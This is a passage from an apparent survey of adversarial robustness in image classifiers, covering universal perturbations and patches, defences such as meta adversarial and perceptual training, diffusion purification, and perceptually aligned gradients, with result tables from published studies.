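The largest gains came on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network assigns every pixel a label such as road, car or vegetation. The targeted attack succeeded if the perturbation made the network's output match the labels of one particular other scene on at least 95% of pixels. The table shows the smallest budgets, out of 255, at which the attacks succeeded.

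| Attack | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial | Shared adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Tailored to each picture, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The two adversarially trained networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, although standard training used a perturbation budget of 8 and shared training used a budget of 30. A perturbation shared across several images does less harm to each, so the network can train on larger perturbations without losing as much accuracy.

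### Why the remaining perturbations are visible

Universal perturbations for ordinary networks look like faint, fine-grained noise. After shared adversarial training, the perturbations that still work are easy to see, and on Cityscapes they clearly show patterns from the target scene.

Mummadi and colleagues explain this by noting that a universal attack can only add features, whereas a tailored attack on a street scene both added patches of vegetation and weakened the edges of real windowsills. Once faint noise no longer affects the network, a universal attacker has to add strong patterns that resemble the target.

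This also explains the trade-off in the last row of the table. Shared training mostly exposes the network to added patterns, so it gives less protection against attacks that erase existing ones. Universal training on CIFAR-10 shows a similar trade-off. It gives higher accuracy than PGD training under a universal attack but much lower accuracy under tailored attacks (17.2% compared with 45.8%).

At the largest budgets, the attacks are no longer evidence of a flaw in the network, because some of the CIFAR-10 perturbations hide a cat so completely that a person could not recognise it either. A budget of 111.7 is close to half the pixel range, and a budget slightly over half would let an attacker turn any picture grey. By this measure, adversarial training comes close to removing small universal perturbations on these datasets, at least for the attacks the researchers tried.

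### Universal patches

Adversarial training did much worse against universal patches. A patch replaces a small area of the picture instead of changing every pixel slightly, and an attacker can print one and place it in a real scene. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) used patches of 24 × 24 pixels on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of 64 × 64 pictures. Each patch covered about 14% of the picture, and its position varied.

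| Training | No patch | Strongest patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| Standard adversarial | 57% | 6% |
| Shared adversarial | 58% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial | 49% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial | 59% | 53% |

All the adversarially trained networks had trained on patches, but they still failed because those patches were too weak or too similar to one another. The network with universal training, for example, kept 41% accuracy against patches that the attacker optimised from random noise, but only 9% when the attacker started from pieces of real pictures.

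Meta adversarial training, proposed by Metzen and colleagues, keeps a library of 1,000 patches. Each patch has its own target class and step size, and starts as a shrunken training image. For each training image, the method draws five patches, picks the one that causes the highest loss, and improves it with five gradient steps. The network trains on the image with the improved patch, and the stored patch moves a quarter of the way towards the improved version. The library gradually accumulates strong and varied patches that would take far too long to compute from scratch for each batch. The variety matters, because worst-case accuracy fell from 53% to 23% when the library started from random noise instead of real images.

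The method also worked on a traffic-light detector. A patch covering 0.45% of the picture reduced an ordinary detector's average precision, a score that penalises both missed lights and false detections, from 0.41 to 0.09. Under attack, the score was 0.26 with universal training and 0.38 with the best version of meta training. The patch reduced the share of real lights that the universally trained detector found only from 47% to 45%, but it could make the detector report lights that were not there.

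Metzen and colleagues also tested ordinary universal perturbations, which cover the whole picture, with a budget of 20/255. Standard adversarial training gave 48% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 21% under the strongest attack. Universal training gave 46% and 17%, and meta training gave 48% and 39%. These drops of 9 to 29 points are far larger than the 1 or 2 points on CIFAR-10. Compared with the CIFAR-10 tests, the budget was two and a half times as large, there were twenty times as many classes, and the attackers tried many more settings, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

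The choice of attack settings affected the measured accuracy. The researchers tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum on each network, with several starting points, and kept the lowest accuracy. If they had started only from random noise, the network with standard adversarial training would have scored 33% instead of 21%. The problem was worse with patches. Only a few of the random-start settings greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks with standard or shared training, so a researcher who tried one or two settings could easily have called those networks robust.

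### Uneven protection across classes

Average accuracy can also hide differences between classes. Benz and colleagues found that a universal perturbation against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy on every class except birds. Perturbations built separately for each class reduced accuracy to around 10% or less on all ten classes. After universal adversarial training, birds, cats, deer and dogs were still easier to attack than the other classes.

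They therefore changed universal training to maintain one perturbation per class. In their tests on a wide residual network, this raised accuracy under a universal attack from 89.8% to 94.8%, only 0.1 points below accuracy on unaltered pictures. The animal classes improved a great deal but remained the weakest.

The 94.8% figure is for a single perturbation applied to all classes. Benz and colleagues argue that attackers cannot use class-specific perturbations in practice because they do not know a picture's class in advance. This is true of attackers who must handle arbitrary pictures, but someone who wants to disguise one kind of object, such as a stop sign, knows the class and can build a perturbation for it.

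### Democratic Training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and people often use networks that others have trained. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, propose a way to repair a trained network using at most 5% of its training data. They noticed that universal perturbations concentrate the activity of a network's deeper layers in a few neurons. They measure this concentration by converting a layer's activations into probabilities p and computing the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when a few neurons dominate.

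Their method changes pictures to lower this entropy, then trains the network to classify them correctly, without needing to compute a universal perturbation. Across seven networks and five datasets, the share of pictures that a universal perturbation pushed into the attacker's chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 2 points.

The 2.8% figure is too optimistic as a measure of white-box robustness because the researchers built those perturbations for the unrepaired networks. When they built new ones for six of the repaired networks, the attacks succeeded on 23.6% of pictures on average and 40.9% in the worst case. Average accuracy under these new attacks was 48.6%, since many pictures were assigned to a wrong class other than the target. This is still a large improvement for a repair that takes so little compute, but the repaired networks remain vulnerable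 to universal perturbations.

Sun and colleagues report that after standard adversarial training with the same small dataset and number of attack steps, attacks still succeeded 45.5% of the time, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 16.8 points. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked pictures, lowered the success rate to 2.2% but reduced accuracy by 11 points. The main advantage of Democratic Training over TRADES is therefore that it reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures less.

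### Newer attacks

Universal attacks have improved since the first tests of adversarially trained networks. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the perturbation on harder cases. For each batch of pictures, their method slightly adjusts a copy of the network's weights to lower the loss, then adjusts the pictures to lower it further. It then updates the perturbation to raise the loss. The adjustments start small and grow as the attack proceeds.

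With a budget of 10/255 and 10,000 pictures, this attack changed an average of 95.9% of labels on five ordinary ImageNet networks, compared with 82.5% for the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Its advantage over the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues is much larger when the attacker has little data. On ResNet-152, the new attack changed 83.9% of labels with 500 pictures, while the gradient method changed 18.9%. With 10,000 pictures, they changed 92.9% and 90.3%.

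Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 pictures for only ten classes, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network did so well. But experiments by Metzen and colleagues suggest that better starting points and settings could still lower its score. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against defences that clean the picture before classification, not against adversarially trained networks. One of these defences adds random noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. The new attack changed 39.7% of labels against this defence and the older gradient method changed 37.8%, so the new attack lost most of the advantage it had on undefended networks.

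Attackers can also search without using gradients, which helps when a defence masks the gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Gupta et al., 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate perturbations and keeps the best ones. A perturbation built on the network GoogLeNet lowered that network's accuracy by 29.2% and the accuracy of the larger ResNet-50 by 45.2%.

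### Larger datasets and budgets

The CIFAR-10 results may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, a universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of Benz and colleagues' PGD-trained network by only 0.7 points. However, the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 60.5%, compared with 81.9% after ordinary training. With their class-specific training, accuracy was 77.1% on unaltered pictures and 74.0% under attack. Their test on larger pictures used only ten ImageNet classes.

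Most of these experiments also test each network at the budget used to train it. Protection against tailored attacks can disappear quickly above that budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained with ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, classified 72.98% of images correctly under PGD at ε = 0.1 but only 8.35% at ε = 0.2. A network trained with ε = 0.2 classified 68.24% correctly at ε = 0.2.

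Protection against universal perturbations seems to extend further. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, standard adversarial training with a budget of only 2/255 raised the budget needed to fool 75% of pictures from 14.9 to between 28 and 33. The exact figure depended on how much weight the training gave to attacked pictures. This measure is lenient, though, because a network can be wrong on half of all pictures at a budget well below the one needed to fool 75%.

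## Experiments with kinds of attack not used in training

Adversarial training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another. Most experiments limit how far pixel values may move, but there are many other ways to alter a picture without altering what it shows. Researchers have tested adversarially trained networks on several of them:

- ℓ1 changes, which limit the sum of all the shifts in pixel values, so the attacker can change a few values a lot
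- spatial warping, which moves pixels short distances
- recolouring, which shifts the picture's colours
- JPEG changes, which alter the frequency coefficients that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels
- simulated fog and snow, where the attacker controls the pattern of the fog or the brightness and direction of the snowflakes
- Gabor noise, a striped texture laid over the picture

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed the JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks so that an attacker can follow a gradient, as in PGD. They also adapted a warping attack, in which every pixel has an arrow pointing to the place its new value comes from, and the attacker adjusts the arrows until the network makes an error. Smoothing the arrows keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. Optimising the change makes a large difference, since light snow designed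 by an attacker exposes more errors than heavy random snow.

### One network, four attacks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained copies of the image network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, each against a single kind of attack. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly. A picture counts in the last column only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attack budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

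| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Some robustness carries over to kinds of attack not used in training. Training on ℓ∞ attacks gives 54.5% accuracy under recolouring, not far below the 65.0% from training on recolouring itself. But the same network has only 4.8% accuracy under warping, and the network trained on warping has almost no resistance to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

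The ℓ∞-trained network fails because the other attacks can produce images outside the region it trained on. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker can change 100 values by 0.1 each, about three times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Warping can also exceed that limit, since moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by almost their full range.

### When training on one attack makes another worse

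Comparing attacks at a single size can mislead, because one of them may be stronger. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore tested 32 attacks of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks at six sizes each, and ℓ1 and warping attacks at seven each. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against each type of attack at a range of sizes.

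Once the warping used in training passed a certain size, increasing it further generally improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under all the other attacks. This pattern held across the range of sizes, so it does not depend on one badly matched pair of attack budgets. Compared with training on ℓ∞ attacks, training on ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others.

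The second Kang study turned this into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen attacks". It uses ℓ1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks at six sizes each. For each attack, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as a network trained on that attack. The unforeseen-attack score is the average over the six attacks. The table shows results for ResNet-50, with budgets given on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

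| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, and ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training triples the unforeseen-attack score, so its benefit extends beyond the attack used in training. But raising ε from 4 to 16 improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowers the unforeseen-attack score by 5. A test limited to ℓ∞ attacks would show only the improvement. Adding ℓ∞ training to ℓ2 training doubles the computation for almost no gain.

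Both studies used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network assigns the input to a particular wrong class, picked at random. This is harder than causing an error of any kind, so the networks would probably do worse against untargeted attacks.

### Model size, data and architecture

In networks without adversarial training, greater size alone improved robustness to unforeseen attacks only slightly. In Kang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-UA, ResNet-18 scored 12.0, the deeper ResNet-50 13.2 and the much larger ResNeXt-101 13.4. Training the ResNeXt-101 on roughly a thousand times as many images, about a billion, raised its score to 19.0. AugMix, which trains on images altered by random mixtures of simple edits, raised ResNet-50's score by more, from 13.2 to 23.2, without any adversarial examples.

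With adversarial training, the effect of size depends on the architecture. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained two modern kinds of network on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, then also tested them on ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. One was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture. The other was the vision transformer (ViT), which splits the picture into a sequence of patches and compares them with one another.

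| Network | Parameters (millions) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, standard first layer | 28.6 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, new first layers | 28.6 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, new first layers | 88.8 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-S, new first layers | 22.8 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B, new first layers | 87.1 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

Tripling the size of ConvNeXt raised its accuracy by nearly 7 points under ℓ∞, the attack used in training, but by less than 1 point under ℓ2, and lowered it by a point under ℓ1. The larger ViT gained 5 to 7 points under all three. Changing ConvNeXt's first layers helped more against the unseen attacks than tripling its size, and added almost no parameters. The standard design cuts the image into separate squares of 4 × 4 pixels, and the new one replaces this step with two layers of overlapping filters. This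 added about 10 points under each unseen attack and only 1 under ℓ∞. It is still not known why the change helps so much.

Stronger data augmentation, which varies the training pictures, raised the accuracy of the ConvNeXt with the standard first layer from 41.6% to 46.5% under ℓ∞ attacks but lowered it from 42.4% to 38.1% under ℓ2 attacks. These tests all use bounded pixel changes, so they do not show whether the larger ViT would also resist warping or fog.

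### Why robustness to different attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
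- Each weak feature has mean y·η and a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is therefore right 97.7% of the time.

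A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04, which can barely move that feature. It fails against an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2, which can change the feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the 10,000 weak features resists the ℓ1 attacker, which can move their sum by only 2. But the ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum by 400, enough to make one class look like the other.

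Combining the features more cleverly does not help. On inputs from class +1, the ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak feature by 2η, so that the weak features point to −1 while the strong feature still points to +1. On inputs from class −1, the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, which produces exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so its error rates on them must add up to 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

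A similar theorem covers rotations and small translations, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to one of N positions. The average error is then at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as N grows.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data is much simpler than photographs. The proof assumes that every useful feature is vulnerable to one of the two attacks, and nobody has shown this for photographs. The proof still rules out a general guarantee that enough parameters or data will make a network resist several attacks together.

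### Training on several attacks at once

On CIFAR-10 the conflict is much milder than in the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on ℓ∞ attacks and another on ℓ1 attacks, and each was tested against the kind of attack it was trained on. They classified 71.0% and 66.2% of pictures correctly. Without a conflict, one network could classify at most 66.2% correctly under both attacks. A network trained on whichever attack did more damage to each picture reached 61.1% under both, while the ℓ∞-trained network reached 16.4%.

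The gap is much larger for Laidlaw and colleagues' four attacks. Networks trained on one attack each classify at least 47.8% of pictures correctly under that attack, but a single network trained on the most damaging of the four for each picture classifies only 21.4% correctly under all of them. The computation needed for this kind of training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh's networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they were large enough to fit it. Their failures were on new pictures, as in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. A larger network may still generalise better.

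An attacker can also combine kinds of attack that a network has trained on only separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on ℓ∞ noise and on rotations with translations, each at full strength, then tested them on weaker versions of the two together, such as half the allowed rotation with half the noise budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% under the worse of the two separate attacks to 56.0% under the most damaging mixture. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had less effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

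On MNIST, training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together produced gradient masking. The network's first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks ℓ∞ noise well because most MNIST pixels are black. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks missed these changes. The network seemed robust to all three norms until gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. Adversarial training can thus make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network robust to the perturbations they search for.

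### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of adding attacks to a list, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to train on every change that people would not notice. Nobody can compute that set directly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network, rescales the outputs of its internal layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between them:

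d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of rescaled outputs for picture x. To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of original and attacked pictures, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max formula, but the inner maximum covers all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. The attack approximates this maximum by increasing the classification loss while penalizing any distance above ε. The network that measures the distance can be the one being trained or a separate one, such as AlexNet.

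The table compares this method with training on all four attacks, again for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under a stronger version of the LPIPS attack.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, most damaging | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
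| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The AlexNet version did better under all four attacks together than networks trained on those attacks, although it had trained on none of them. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the best perceptual network classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks tested, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, however, perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 71.6%, and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 20 points lower than after ℓ∞ training.

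These attacks were new to the network only in a limited sense. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS set contains a large part of the other attacks in the test. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this, since nearly every picture vulnerable to ℓ2 or warping attacks was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack. Perceptual training thus works mainly by covering a larger set of attacks, and universal patches, which people can plainly see, may fall outside that set.

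The protection is weak even within that region. The AlexNet version was trained with an LPIPS budget of 1, but the stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 9.8% with a budget of 0.5. The faster attack used in training evidently missed many damaging changes. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs, which raised accuracy under the LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. However, the share of pictures classified correctly under all four of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

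### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to clean each picture before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Their method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the attacked picture, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

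Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures steadily closer together, so enough noise will drown out the attack. But too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, and the diffusion model may then replace it with a different object.

DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training, so every attack is new to it. With a ResNet-50 on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, Nie and colleagues reported 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 and 55.0% under warping, using the same attack budgets as Laidlaw and colleagues. The method is slow, and Nie and colleagues expected it to fail against colour changes because diffusion models are sensitive to them.

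Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim later defeated DiffPure. DiffPure's original scores are therefore poor evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. Lee and Kim also proposed an improved version, but they tested it only with the attack that had broken the old one, not with an attack designed for it. Purification is hard to test because a white-box attacker needs gradients through the whole cleaning process. Nie and colleagues estimated these gradients by solving a second equation, which is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small.

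Räber and colleagues studied a form of purification that needs less computation, in which the picture is compressed and reconstructed. On ImageNet, with attacks designed for each defence and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 5.2% accuracy with JPEG compression and up to 39.0% with learned compressors that fill in realistic detail. The higher figure is slightly above the 33% to 36% that Singh and colleagues list for ResNet-50s with adversarial training. But Räber and colleagues mostly used attacks of only ten steps, while the adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack. With a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 8.0% with the best of the realistic compressors.

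### Why a list of attacks cannot vouch for the next one

Dai and colleagues formalize the problem. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that the attacker uses. The loss under T is at least the loss under S, but the definitions don't limit how much higher it can be.

Dai and colleagues prove a limit that depends on how far the changes in T can move a network's internal features. A defender who does not know T cannot measure this distance and has to infer it from how far the features move under S. That inference works for linear features and sets defined by norms. It fails most simply when S contains only the unaltered picture, because the features then do not move under S, however much they move under T. They leave open whether the inference is valid for neural networks in general, and note that their bounds can be loose.

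Their penalty, which discourages movement under S, was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks. It raised the share of pictures classified correctly under a wider set of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

A longer list of test attacks gives better evidence than a short one, but it does not predict accuracy under future attacks the way a held-out set of pictures predicts accuracy on future pictures. The held-out and future pictures come from the same source, whereas an attacker chooses the next attack because it works. For example, the network trained on the most damaging of four attacks had 21.4% accuracy on those four and 1.1% under the LPIPS attack. Kang and colleagues accordingly describe ImageNet-UA as a varied test, not a guarantee against every conceivable attack. They also advise against training on its six attacks,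 because the score would then no longer measure performance on unseen attacks.

A more modest goal is to repair a network quickly after each new attack appears. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) require a defender to keep the loss under known attacks below a limit, but allow a higher limit for a short period after a new attack appears. The defender trains the network on the first attack, then fine-tunes it whenever another becomes known. In their experiments, fine-tuning took 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the initial training.

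Fine-tuning only on the new attack makes the network lose some of its resistance to the old ones. To reduce this effect, Dai and colleagues penalise the distance between a network's class scores for the original picture and for the attacked one. They prove that the gap between the losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move those scores, plus an error term for the finite sample of pictures. In a sequence of attacks that included ℓ2, warping and recolouring, the penalty raised the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under all three by 5.48 percentage points.

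This approach depends on the defender finding out about the new attack. Until then, the network has only whatever protection carries over from earlier training, and an attacker who keeps the method secret can go on using it.

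## Evidence from gradients and human perception

Testing a network against known attacks can't show that it will resist new ones, so some researchers have looked for signs of robustness in the network itself. The sign they have studied most is the input gradient, which gives the rate at which a class's score changes as each pixel value increases. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these rates, one for each pixel value, so they can be displayed as a picture of the same size. This picture looks like random speckle for a network with ordinary training, but for an adversarially trained network it usually shows edges and textures that people recognise as features of the class.

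*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that robust networks learn different features from ordinary ones, closer to those that people use. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) then used one adversarially trained classifier to generate images. The method repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the score of a chosen class, which amounts to a targeted attack with a very large perturbation budget. It generated new pictures, filled in missing regions, sharpened blurred pictures and turned one kind of object into another, although the network had been trained only to classify.

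Adversarial training is not the only way to get this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the picture:

f_smooth(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

The averaging makes it possible to prove that the prediction stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of x. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of standard deviation 0.5 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). They used PGD to push images towards randomly chosen classes with an ℓ2 budget of 40, enough to change every value by about 26/255. Images perturbed against the smoothed network acquired features of the target class, while those perturbed against an ordinary network only became grainier.

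More noise gave better pictures, with the attack tending to produce one coherent object at σ = 1 and scattered fragments of the object at σ = 0.25. The pictures still had obvious faults, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, with no count of how often people recognise them. Still, it makes it unlikely that recognisable gradients are merely a side effect of training on PGD attacks.

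### Training for recognisable gradients

If robust networks have recognisable gradients, giving a network such gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training on any attacked pictures. They added a term to the usual loss:

L_total = L + λ × Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c)) ]

Here ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c, g(x, c) is a target direction that should make x look more like class c, and λ is the weight of the added term. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target direction point the same way, and it does not depend on the gradient's length. The researchers wanted to test direction alone because earlier work had suggested that shrinking gradients makes networks more robust.

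Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three simply point from x towards a representative of class c, which is either one arbitrary training picture, the average picture of the class, or the most similar picture in the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

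∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

The first term on the right points towards more probable pictures of class c, and the second points towards more probable pictures of any kind. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part that is specific to c.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
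|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradients towards the nearest picture | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All four versions became substantially more robust to ℓ2 attacks. Under those attacks, the diffusion version came within about 5 points of ℓ2 adversarial training, but under ℓ∞ attacks it was almost 14 points below ℓ∞ adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust.

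Networks trained for aligned gradients were also fairly robust to attacks with a larger ℓ2 budget. At ε = 1, the diffusion version classified 30.4% of images correctly, compared with 18.8% after ℓ2 adversarial training and 25.3% after ℓ∞ training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, however, its accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 8.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

The method looks best in settings where adversarial training does badly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 43.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. It also beat adversarial training on a vision transformer trained from scratch, but that comparison is weak because the ℓ∞-trained transformer classified only 62.2% of unaltered images correctly. Singh and colleagues have since shown that transformers can do very well with a better training recipe. More usefully, adding the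 gradient term to TRADES raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 57.4% to 62.7% under ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between existing networks. It is less clear that the gain in robustness comes from making the gradients recognisable. Pointing every gradient for "cat" at the same arbitrary cat image produced most of the gain under ℓ2 attacks, but it also makes the gradient change smoothly from one input to the next. That smoothness could make a network harder to attack whatever the gradient looks like.

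### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A 2024 defence put the connection to a harder test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a classifier around it:

1. Make copies of the picture at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. Add noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, then stack the copies into a single input.
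2. Train a separate classifier on each of many internal layers. An attack that makes the last layer report a car instead of a dog leaves most of the earlier layers still reporting a dog.
3. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. Then, for each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it. The final score of a class is its third-highest remaining score.

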